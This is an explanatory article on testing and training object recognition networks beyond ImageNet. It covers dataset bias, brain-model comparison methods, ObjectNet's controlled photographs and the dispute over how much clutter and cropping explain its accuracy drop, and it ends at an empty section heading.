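# Testing and training object recognition models beyond ImageNet: ObjectNet, ecoset and ecologically realistic visual experience

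## ImageNet, the visual brain and the question of experience (before 2019)

An object recognition model is a computer program that takes a photograph and names the object in it. Since 2012 nearly all such models have been deep neural networks, and for much of that time researchers have trained and tested them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Neuroscientists also use these networks as working models of how the brain recognises objects.

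ImageNet differs from everyday visual experience, though. Its pictures tend to show one large object near the middle of the frame, from an angle the photographer chose. Its categories include 120 breeds of dog but none for man, woman or child. Researchers have responded in two ways. Some built new test sets, with household objects in unusual poses and places, to measure how much models rely on ImageNet's regularities. Others changed the training by choosing images based on what people see and talk about, using video from cameras on infants' heads, or blurring the early images to imitate a newborn's eyesight. Both groups want to know whether more realistic experience makes models less brittle, more like the human visual system, or both, since one doesn't guarantee the other.

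### How a network learns to name objects

*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes a deep network as many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. The units sit in layers. The first layer receives pixel values, and the last has one unit per category; the category with the highest value is the network's answer. Most of the networks in this history are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, so a filter for vertical edges works as well in a corner as in the centre. The values that an image produces inside the layers are called its features, and neuroscientists compare them with brain activity.

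Before training, the weights are random numbers and the network's answers are no better than guesses. The training program feeds in a batch of labelled photographs and measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this with the next batch, and goes through the whole collection many times. The choice of photographs matters so much because nobody programs in a description of a dog, and any regularity in the photographs that helps to separate the labels can end up in the weights, including the lawn behind the dog.

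Researchers grade the result on photographs that they kept out of training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's highest-scoring category is the correct one. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is anywhere among the five highest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the reason for the leniency: with more than a million images they could afford only one label per picture, so a photograph with the label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a network that answered "apple" would not really be wrong. In their notation, image $i$ has the label $C_i$, the network offers five labels $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$, and $d$ is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Over $N$ images the top-5 error is

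$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

and top-5 accuracy is one minus that. Guessing at random among 1,000 categories gives 0.5% top-5 accuracy and 0.1% top-1.

In the 2012 round of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which was not a deep network. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks. The contest ended in 2017 because there was little room left for improvement. Wichmann and Geirhos note that top-5 error has since fallen below 1%.

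### Where ImageNet's photographs came from

"ImageNet" can mean the full database or the subset used in the ImageNet challenge. The full database had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that when people speak of a model trained on ImageNet, they usually mean the 2012 version of the challenge subset, which has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for testing.

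ImageNet's builders started with WordNet, a lexical database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, and aimed to find pictures for most of the sets. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the team typed each set's synonyms into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team added queries, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for "whippet", and translated the words into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked at each candidate next to a definition and voted on whether the object was there. A picture needed more votes to be accepted as a Burmese cat than as a cat. The labels were accurate by this standard, with five errors in the 1,500 test images the team checked by hand.

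Nobody considered how often people see each kind of object, or from what viewpoint. The categories were also chosen for practical reasons. In 2010 the organisers drew them at random from those available and removed the obscure ones. In 2011 they replaced 321, partly because a category like "New Zealand beach" has no edges to draw a box around. In 2012 they swapped in 90 dog breeds to test whether algorithms could make fine distinctions, and the list has stayed the same since. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds; Hardt and Recht count 118, leaving out wolves, foxes and wild dogs, and call the whole selection rather skewed. To a neuroscientist, the missing categories are stranger than the number of dog breeds. In *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2021) contrast the absence of human categories with the human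 visual system, which has several regions with a strong preference for faces and bodies.

Many of ImageNet's pictures come from photo-sharing sites such as Flickr, and Barbu, Mayo and colleagues point out in *ObjectNet* that people upload the photographs they want others to see. Hardly anyone shares a picture of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, so the chairs are usually upright, in decent light and in rooms where chairs belong. Objects also fill an average of 35.8% of the image across the ImageNet challenge categories, compared with 24.1% in PASCAL VOC, an older set with 20 categories. However, the 537 ImageNet categories with the smallest objects also average 24.1%.

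Researchers had worried about such regularities before deep networks arrived. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros described a test they called "Name That Dataset!". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection a new image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier should have done no better than chance, 8%. It scored 39%, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data. Differences in subject matter, such as city streets versus countryside, could explain some of that, so they repeated the test using only cropped images of cars from five collections. The classifier scored 61%, where chance was 20%. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

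They also measured how much this hurts performance by training car classifiers on each of six collections and testing them on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. The one trained on ImageNet fell from 57.4 to 34.4. But the ImageNet classifier for people rose from 20.7 to 33.9, evidently because two of the other collections were very easy. A change in score between two test sets therefore reflects both how unfamiliar the new images are and how hard they are, and the two effects can't be separated from the score alone. Because these were small classifiers on hand-designed features, the experiment is better evidence about the collections than about later networks.

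Torralba and Efros name several sources of dataset bias. Collectors pick certain kinds of images (selection bias). Photographers take similar pictures of similar things (capture bias). They place objects in the centre, and an image search for "mug" brings up mugs with the handle on the right. Labellers disagree over words such as "grass" and "lawn". A dataset for recognising cars also needs images without cars, and these may be too few or too similar to teach a model the difference.

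The usual name for the general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data a model was trained on and the kind it meets in a test. The mugs show why it can go unnoticed. Suppose a network has come to rely on the handle's being on the right. If its test images come from the same search engines, their handles are on the right too, and the accuracy looks fine. Only pictures from some other source will expose the fault. (Mirroring half of the training images would cure this particular one. No such trick turns the picture of an upright chair into a picture of its underside.)

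Torralba and Efros gave reasons to blame the data and reasons to blame the learning algorithm. If the only cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could work out that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car. But they observed that people also learn to see in a narrow environment full of local peculiarities, and their vision copes.

### Why neuroscientists took an interest

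In people and monkeys, object recognition depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that starts in the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, and runs forward through intermediate areas such as V4 to the temporal lobe. Neurons in V1 respond to edges. In monkeys, the stream ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the activity of a group of neurons is enough to distinguish a chair from a face across large changes in position, size and angle. By the early 2010s, neuroscientists had decent mathematical models of V1 but nothing comparable for IT.

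In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed two macaques 5,760 images, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The images were computer renderings of objects from eight categories, at many sizes, positions and angles, on randomly chosen natural scenes so that the background gave no clue to the object. The team ran the same images through thousands of small convolutional networks and scored each network on how well its output separated the eight categories and how well it predicted the recordings.

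Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen settings, and 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for better recognition, which used no neural data. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as networks from a separate search that optimised for predicting IT directly. A larger, four-layer network built to maximise recognition performance accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer was the best match for V4. A hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every category label predicted IT clearly less well than this network, so the network's match to IT involved more than category information.

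None of these networks had been trained on ImageNet. The images had random backgrounds and heavy rotation, and were if anything the opposite of ImageNet's. Researchers went on to use the same method with ImageNet models, training a network for recognition and then examining its internal representations. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) calls this method a standard tool for modelling primate vision, even though it finds that above about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate models tend to match the brain less well.

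The 2014 result left open how much the choice of training images matters. If learning to recognise objects makes a network's features resemble those in IT, then the resemblance should depend on which objects the network learns to recognise and which pictures it learns from. Mehrer and colleagues call the resemblance between trained networks and the primate brain surprising because the usual training sets were designed as engineering challenges.

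### Comparing a model with a brain

Electrodes in monkeys record from single neurons or small clusters. Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and gives one number for each, summarising the activity of a great many neurons. A typical study shows a volunteer hundreds of images and keeps the pattern of activity across one region's voxels for each image.

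A network layer also gives a pattern for every image, but no unit in the layer corresponds to any particular voxel. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini's *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) presented a method, RSA, that compares the two systems without matching units to voxels. It tests whether pairs of images that produce similar patterns in one system also do so in the other.

Take three images, a face, a dog and a cup. For each pair, correlate the two brain patterns across voxels and subtract the result from 1. If the patterns for the face and the dog correlate at 0.6, their dissimilarity is 0.4. Do the same with the patterns in a network layer. With invented numbers:

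| Pair | Brain | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| face and dog | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| face and cup | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| dog and cup | 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Brain and model agree that the face and the dog are the most alike. They disagree about which pair is furthest apart. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, advise comparing ranks instead of raw values, because nobody knows exactly how distances between neural patterns translate into distances between fMRI patterns. The rank differences here are 0, 1 and −1, so the sum of their squares is 2, and Spearman's rank correlation is

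$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3\,(3^2 - 1)} = 0.5$$

Three images give only three pairs, which is far too few. The 92 images of one much-used fMRI experiment give 4,186.

Whether a score of 0.5 is good depends on the data, because scanner noise and differences between people would keep even a perfect model from reaching 1. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score a perfect model would reach, and Nili and colleagues give it a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the mean correlation between each participant's dissimilarities and the average of all the other participants'. The upper bound includes the participant in the average, which raises the correlation slightly. If a model's mean score over all participants is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.8, the model reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, of the lower bound. If the scans were noisier and the lower bound were 0.55, the same score would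 be 91%. A high percentage can therefore reflect a good model or poor data, and a model can even exceed 100% of the lower bound.

The other main method, linear encoding, does tie the model to individual recording sites, and Yamins and colleagues used it for the figures above. For one site in IT, they looked for the weighted sum of the network's features that best reproduced the site's responses to a set of sample images:

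$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_k w_k f_{ik}$$

Here $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $i$, and the fitting chooses the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. They then kept the weights fixed, predicted the site's responses to images not used in the fitting, and corrected the score for how much the site's responses varied across repeated showings of the same image. The model's score for a brain area is the median over its sites.

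The methods differ mainly in the fitting step. Imagine a layer with 1,000 features, of which ten respond to faces, and a brain region that responds almost only to faces. Linear encoding can put large weights on the ten and almost none on the rest, so the model will score well. RSA as described here counts all 1,000 features equally, so the other 990 outweigh the ten and the score is low. Mehrer and colleagues left out fitting because they wanted to know whether a network has the right mix of features, and fitting can hide a wrong mix. Someone who only wants to know whether the network contains the needed information may reasonably prefer to fit. The choice of method can change how good a model looks. When Yamins and colleagues compared dissimilarities calculated from their model's fitted predictions with those of the IT sites, the match came close to the noise ceiling, but the same predictions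 left about half of the explainable variance at single sites unexplained. Researchers have since disputed what such scores can establish.

### Two meanings of "ecological"

Researchers often use the term "ecological validity" for realism in either a model's test or its training history. ObjectNet, a test, consists of photographs that people took of objects in their own homes, and a good score on it is a sign that a model can handle images other than shared snapshots. For training, Mehrer and colleagues built ecoset, choosing its categories by how often English speakers say the category's name and how concrete a thing it names. A model can do well in one sense and badly in the other. A network trained on enough web photographs might pass any test of household objects, although children don't learn to see that way, and a network trained on a faithful copy of a child's visual history might still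 fail such a test.

How realistic a set of images is also depends on whose visual experience it is meant to represent. Torralba and Efros remark that it makes little sense to speak of an unbiased picture of the visual world without specifying the observer and the task, since a bird and a human see different worlds. An adult and a three-month-old also see quite different things in the same kitchen.

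A training history has several parts that can vary independently: which objects appear and how often, how they are viewed, the quality of the images, and their order. The 2012 ImageNet set has between 732 and 1,300 training images for every category, while a child at home sees the same few cups repeatedly and may never see a whippet. A toddler turns a toy over in both hands, seeing it close up, half hidden by fingers and changing smoothly from moment to moment. ImageNet instead has single photographs of many different toys, usually from the front. Web photographs are mostly sharp, but a newborn's vision is blurred and poor in contrast. Standard training also shuffles the photographs, so the first batch is much like the last, whereas an infant sees blurred images before sharp ones and may spend weeks in the same three rooms.

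An experimenter can change one of these and hold the rest fixed, for example by blurring ImageNet's photographs. But replacing ImageNet with video from a child's head camera changes the objects, the views, the image quality and possibly the order at once, and usually also the amount of data and the supply of labels. If the model's similarity to the brain then rises or falls, the comparison alone does not show which change was responsible.

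## ObjectNet and the dispute over its performance drop (2019 to 2021)

Torralba and Efros had shown that classifiers usually lose accuracy when their test images come from a different collection than their training images, but such a loss can have many causes at once. Barbu and colleagues, a team from MIT and IBM, wanted a test set with controls like those in a laboratory experiment. For ObjectNet, an app randomly chose the room, the camera angle and the rotation of each object, so a network that had learned to associate chairs with standing upright beside a table would get little help from that association.

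Barbu and colleagues presented ObjectNet in December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Six well-known networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. In a question-and-answer post that month, the team wrote that they had expected networks to do worse than people, but had not expected so large a drop. Four months later Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, replied that part of the drop occurred because many of the photographs contain several objects and nothing indicated which one the networks should name.

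### Photographs made to order

MIT News' *This object-recognition dataset stumped the world’s best computer vision models* reports that the team took three years to work out the method and build the app, and another year to collect the photographs. They began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 for practical reasons. For example, beds are hard to move, fire alarms are a safety risk, and workers couldn't agree on what an armband is. They dropped another 52, including golf clubs, because they were too rare. Of the remaining 313 classes, 113 match ImageNet categories.

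The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that ImageNet's builders had used to check labels. Each worker saw a list of ten objects and picked one they had at home, or asked for ten more. The app offered the most common objects less often, because they would have far outnumbered the rest if the lists had been purely random. The classes averaged about 160 photographs each, with a standard deviation of 44.

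The app described the object in one to four words and showed no example, because a picture of a mug would have led people to look for a similar mug. Forks and spoons were an exception, because people disagreed so much about which side was which that the team supplied rough sketches. The app then assigned the worker one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. That makes 600 combinations, so a class with 160 photographs covers at most about a quarter of them.

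The app used an animation on the phone's screen to show workers how to turn each object, because rotations are hard to describe in words. The animation showed a box with labels on two of its faces, such as the front and the top of a chair, turning from the object's normal position to the assigned one. A second animation showed where to take the picture from. The worker then turned the real object in the same way and lined it up with a copy of the box drawn over the camera image. Objects that look the same from all sides needed only one labelled axis, and round ones needed none. With these aids, people came within about 20 degrees of the assigned rotation. The app didn't explain how to keep an object in position, so some workers held it and others propped it up.

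Workers submitted 95,824 photographs, 5,982 people in total taking part. The team checked every photograph by hand and kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object, and the team removed these because networks generally recognise them easily. Another 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share a workplace, which would have repeated the same few backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some photographs had more than one fault. MIT News adds that some workers tried to help by sticking labels on their objects or setting them against white backgrounds. The team told its checkers to reject only clear violations, so photographs that are hard for people to recognise stayed in.

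This procedure limits ObjectNet to indoor things that a person can pick up and turn without damage or danger. Barbu and colleagues also admit that some objects are more likely to be in somebody's hand, that certain classes tend to come in particular colours, and that nothing guarantees a good range of shapes and materials within a class. Some objects are also much easier to turn than others, so poses still differ between classes. One of the paper's conference reviewers objected that the team had not controlled clutter or occlusion (how much other things hide the object), and that hand-held or oddly balanced objects introduced a new bias. The team named occlusion as something to control next. They also noted that ObjectNet is easy in some respects, because the objects are mostly in full view near the centre of the picture and many of the backgrounds are fairly tidy.

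### A test set with no training set

ObjectNet is only a test set, so networks have no matching training images from which to learn its peculiarities. Barbu and colleagues write that its licence allows research and commercial use but forbids using the images "to tune the parameters of any model". Because the images are public, the rule depends on users' honesty.

The team added one safeguard against ObjectNet images ending up in training data. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove just before showing the image to a network. The licence requires anyone who posts an image online to keep the border. If a web crawler gathering training images picks up some of ObjectNet by accident, the border marks the copies so that a reverse image search can find them. Other researchers had already found a similar overlap between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs,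 which put some published results in doubt.

### The first scores

The six networks were AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018), all among the best of their time. Because they had learned their categories from ImageNet, the team tested them on the 113 classes shared by the two datasets and compared the results with their accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs of those classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet, with about the same drop for top-1 and top-5. MIT News reported a fall from a high of 97% to between 50% and 55%. ResNet-152 had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both datasets, but the gap in accuracy between the datasets stayed roughly constant.

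Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates.

People did far better than the networks. Seven annotators scored around 95%, and most of their consistent mistakes involved an unusual example of an object or a viewpoint that hid nearly all its distinctive features. However, their task was easier, because they could name several objects in the scene and be right if any one matched the label, while networks were limited to one or five guesses. Barbu and colleagues called the human result preliminary and planned to limit viewing time, which later researchers did.

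To find out whether networks could easily adapt to ObjectNet, the team made a one-time exception to their own ban and fine-tuned a network on it. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on a small number of new examples. They took ResNet-152, kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last one. Its top-1 accuracy afterwards was:

| ObjectNet photographs per class used for fine-tuning | 113 shared classes | All 313 classes |
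|---|---|---|
| none | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Eight images per class raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 10 points, compared with an average of about 37 points on eleven other collections in an earlier survey cited by Barbu and colleagues. They concluded that ObjectNet is hard because of its varied poses and places, not because of some quirk of its pictures that a network could quickly learn.

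The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If ObjectNet had differed from ImageNet only in a simple, uniform way, such as the colours phone cameras produce, fine-tuning on a few examples would probably have recovered most of the lost accuracy. But fine-tuning would help as little with a small object on a crowded table, or a photograph with the wrong label, as with an upside-down chair. Retraining only the last layer also limits a network to weighing its existing features differently, so it can't develop new ones for, say, the underside of a chair. The comparison with the other collections is loose too, because ResNet-152 had already been trained on hundreds of ImageNet photographs of every shared class and so had less to gain from eight more. MIT News describes the improvement as slight, but it was a rise from 29% to 50%.

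### Gaps by room, rotation and viewpoint

Barbu and colleagues' most direct evidence about the effects of pose and background is a breakdown of ResNet-152's results on the shared classes. They report gaps between the best and worst results of about 15 points across backgrounds, 20 across rotations and 15 across viewpoints. They write that the scores would be fairly uniform if these properties made no difference.

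The way they calculated the gaps makes this doubtful. For each class they worked out the accuracy in each of the four rooms and ranked the rooms from best to worst. Only then did they average over classes, so the first bar in their chart is the average of every class's best room, whichever room that was. There was a good reason for this. A kitchen may help a network to recognise a frying pan and hurt it with a pillow, and a plain average for all kitchen photographs would hide both effects. But ranking also turns chance differences into a gap. Take two classes with these invented accuracies:

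| | Kitchen | Living room | Bedroom | Bathroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs | 24% | 32% | 23% | 37% |
| Pillows | 35% | 25% | 34% | 22% |
| Average | 29.5% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.5% |

The room averages differ by one point. If each row is first sorted in descending order, the averages become 36%, 33%, 24.5% and 22.5%, and the gap between the highest and lowest is 13.5 points.

The size of this effect in ObjectNet is possible to estimate. Suppose that ResNet-152 has a 29% chance of recognising any photograph, whatever the room. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. The accuracy in a sample of 41 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

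$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The expected difference between the highest and the lowest of four such values is 2.06 standard deviations, which comes to nearly 15 points. So rooms that made no difference at all could produce roughly the gap that the team reported. The same sum for three viewpoints gives about 10 of the 15 points. (Both estimates are somewhat too high, because accuracies in very easy or very hard classes vary less.) Rotation is harder to assess. Fifty rotations leave about three photographs of each per class, and Barbu and colleagues note that some classes had none for certain rotations.

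Rooms and viewpoints may still matter, but the reported gaps are a poor measure of how much. A fairer method would rank the rooms using half of the photographs in each class and measure the gap on the other half. Another would shuffle the room labels at random and subtract the gap that still appears from the reported one.

Barbu and colleagues also claimed that choosing only the better-performing conditions brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level. This impressed one of the paper's reviewers, who thought it ruled out other explanations such as lighting. But the claim has the same weakness. There are more combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation than photographs in a class, so anyone who selects the best conditions after seeing the results is partly selecting the photographs that the network happened to get right.

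### Borji's boxes

Borji objected to the task the networks were given. Researchers usually use "object recognition" to mean naming the object in an image that mostly shows one thing, and "object detection" to mean finding and naming all the objects in a scene. Barbu and colleagues called their six networks "object detectors", but all of them were recognisers, and Borji argued that they should be shown one object at a time, much as people move their eyes from one thing to another. He believed that ObjectNet's photographs were more cluttered than ImageNet's but hadn't counted the objects in them.

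He took all 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared classes and drew a box around the labelled object in each. If a photograph showed several, such as chairs around a table, he tried to fit them all into one box. He then ran six networks on the boxed areas alone and on the whole photographs. Three of the networks, AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, had also been in the original test.

With Borji's code, cropping to the bounding box raised accuracy by 20 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network, with or without cropping, and Borji noticed that those photographs usually contained only a pin and the hand holding it.

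The improvement was only 10 to 15 points, though, when compared with the scores Barbu and colleagues had published. The two figures differ because Borji's networks did worse on whole photographs than the original team's had. He couldn't find out why, since the team had not yet released its code. He suggested they might have adjusted the pixel values differently, or averaged each network's answers over several altered copies of a photograph.

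Image preparation may well be part of the answer. These networks take a small square image, typically 224 pixels on a side, so testers usually shrink a tall phone photograph and cut a square from the middle. *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), Borji's code repository on GitHub, contains an early notebook with the central cut switched off, which squeezes each box into a square whatever its proportions. If he also prepared the whole photographs this way, they would have been distorted, with the object smaller than after a central cut, and low scores would be expected. It isn't clear from the notebook whether he did.

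In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), Borji kept his estimates of 20 to 30 points with his own code and 10 to 15 points against the published scores. He disputed the size of the drop but did not claim that clutter explained all of it. He calculated that adding the full 30 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results would still leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below that on ImageNet, and he recommended ObjectNet as a hard test of generalisation.

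### Other tests of cropping

A group at Google soon used Borji's boxes on a different set of networks. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, which they later revised to include his annotations, compared results on whole photographs and on boxes. Some of their networks had learned from much larger collections, but these three had trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs as the networks in the original dispute:

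| Network | Top-1, whole photograph | Top-1, box | Top-5, whole photograph | Top-5, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers, standard width | 30.8% | 35.1% | 51.8% | 58.7% |
| 101 layers, three times as wide | 34.6% | 40.2% | 56.4% | 63.4% |
| 152 layers, four times as wide | 36.0% | 41.6% | 57.0% | 64.4% |

Using the boxes raised top-1 accuracy by 4 to 6 points and top-5 accuracy by about 7, much smaller gains than Borji had found. The largest network reached 81.3% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so the boxes narrowed the gap between its ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy from about 45 points to about 40.

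The smaller gain may be partly because the networks were already given roughly cropped photographs. Kolesnikov and colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 512 pixels, then cut out a central square 480 pixels wide. This removes about half of a photograph with sides in the ratio 9 to 16, which is common on phones. Since ObjectNet's objects are mostly near the centre, the part removed is largely background, which leaves less for cropping to a box to remove.

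Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested framing without using the boxes. They enlarged or shrank each image, cut squares from different places, and counted the image as correct if a network classified any of the 36 resulting views correctly. The resulting score is an upper limit, since choosing the right view requires knowing the answer. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, went from 36.18% on ObjectNet with the standard crop to 69.60% with the best of the 36 views. Random guessing would have scored 31.85% with that many attempts, so the benefit of better framing is smaller than the rise suggests.

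Allowing 36 attempts per image also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, from 75.75% to 94.46%. Its accuracy was therefore about 40 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet with ordinary framing, and about 25 points lower with the best framing for both. Because ObjectNet has fewer classes, 36 attempts raise the accuracy of random guessing far more there, so 25 points probably understates the remaining gap. Even with 324 views per image, no ImageNet-trained network in the study reached 80% on ObjectNet.

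Taesiri and colleagues also found that views from the middle of ObjectNet's photographs worked up to 23 points better than views from elsewhere, compared with a difference of 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and some of the other collections. They attribute the larger gap to the long, narrow shape of phone photographs, and warn that a model could raise its ObjectNet score by learning to zoom in on the centre without getting better at recognising objects in unusual poses.

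Two object detectors also did much worse on ObjectNet, although detectors locate objects themselves and so should avoid the problem of not knowing which one to name. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 classes. Both had been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with boxes around the objects. He scored them by average precision, which depends on both the names and the positions of the boxes they produce. One fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet, and the other from 49.1 to 20.3. The comparison is rough, because COCO has 80 classes and because Borji marked only one object per photograph, so a detector that found a second, unmarked chair could lose points for it. Still, a fall of more than half is hard to reconcile with the idea that finding the object was the main difficulty.

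### Two effects of a crop

Cutting out a box and enlarging it to fill the frame removes the other objects but also makes the target bigger, so any gain in accuracy can't be credited to reduced clutter alone. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) raises this problem for ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ImageNet-trained networks mostly get wrong. Cropping by hand raised the accuracy of one of the best models on ImageNet-A from 44.73% to 59.63%, but it also enlarged the objects. To isolate the background's effect, the study also describes a version that keeps the object the same size. Borji's notebook enlarges small boxes too, so some of his gain may have come from larger objects rather than reduced clutter.

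Removing the background can also reduce accuracy. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that most models got worse when the background behind oddly positioned objects was replaced with plain grey, and only the strongest improved. When only the background was rotated and the object stayed upright, the weaker models lost some accuracy. For these models, the background contains both useful and misleading cues, and cropping removes both. The 4 to 6 points that Kolesnikov and colleagues found are therefore a net figure, and the harm from misleading backgrounds could be larger.

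Kolesnikov and colleagues also made 3,321 pictures by pasting 81 cut-out objects onto 41 backgrounds, many of them places where the object would be unlikely. Networks trained only on ImageNet sometimes named objects that were absent but would have suited the background. Each object's pose was the same on every background, so this is cleaner evidence that place matters than the breakdown by room. It doesn't show how much of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet is due to place, because a zebra pasted into a kitchen is more unusual than a kettle in a bedroom.

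### Labels and hard photographs

While drawing his boxes, Borji listed other problems. A few photographs had the wrong label, including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Others, such as one of the tennis rackets, were nearly impossible for a person to recognise. Hands covered parts of many objects, a printer stood in dim light, and one container of pet food could be recognised only by reading the writing on it.

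Several ObjectNet classes are also easy to confuse, such as padlocks and combination locks, or bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags. A network that calls a combination lock a padlock has recognised the object reasonably well, but its answer counts as wrong under top-1 accuracy. An answer also counts as wrong if the network names a desk when the labelled object is the lamp on it.

Top-5 accuracy counts many of these mistakes as correct, because the right label only has to be among the model's five highest-ranked guesses. If ResNet-152 had usually recognised the lamp but ranked it just below the desk, the top-5 drop should have been clearly smaller than the top-1 drop, and it wasn't. Borji is right that five guesses don't fully solve the problem in a cluttered room, but ranking errors of this kind can't be the main explanation for the drop.

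He did not count the wrong labels, but the seven annotators' results give a rough limit. If they could find the labelled object about 95% of the time, wrong labels and unrecognisable photographs together make up around 5% of what they saw. This estimate is only as reliable as the small preliminary study it comes from, and it doesn't cover confusable classes, because Barbu and colleagues don't explain how strictly they judged near-synonyms.

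### How much of the drop comes from pose and place

Cropping recovers about 5 points of top-1 accuracy in Kolesnikov and colleagues' tests and 10 to 15 in Borji's comparison with the published scores. Choosing the best view of every image, which is more help than any real system gets, closes about 15 points of the gap for ResNet-50. On this evidence, clutter and framing account for between an eighth and a third of the original 40 to 45 points. Borji's larger figure of 20 to 30 points depends on his own low scores for whole photographs, and the Google result is a reason to doubt that it applies to the networks Barbu and colleagues tested. Bad labels might account for another 5 points at most. At least 20 points of the drop, and probably more, remain after these corrections.

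Unusual poses and viewpoints are the most likely explanation for most of the remaining drop. Cropping an image to the object's bounding box removes most of the room but leaves an upside-down chair upside down, and networks still do badly on the cropped images. The room where an object was photographed probably accounts for less of the remaining drop, though part of its effect is included in the gains from cropping, where it can't be separated from the effects of clutter and object size.

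A third possible explanation is the objects themselves, which the app did not control. Many of the photographs came from outside the United States, and MIT News mentions ripe oranges that are green, bananas of different sizes and clothes in unfamiliar shapes and textures. A network might fail on a green orange even in an ordinary pose. To separate the effects of pose and place from those of the objects, an experimenter would need to photograph each object twice with the same phone, once as people normally see it and once as the app demands.

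Barbu and colleagues took the drop as a sign that recognition networks needed to be redesigned to deal directly with rotation, viewpoint and background. They thought more data would help only up to a point. "You can't view an object from every angle and in every context," Boris Katz, a member of the team, told MIT News. But in 2019 they tested only networks trained on ImageNet, and Kolesnikov and colleagues were already training on collections more than two hundred times as large.

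## Web-scale training and the narrowing gap (2020 to 2026)

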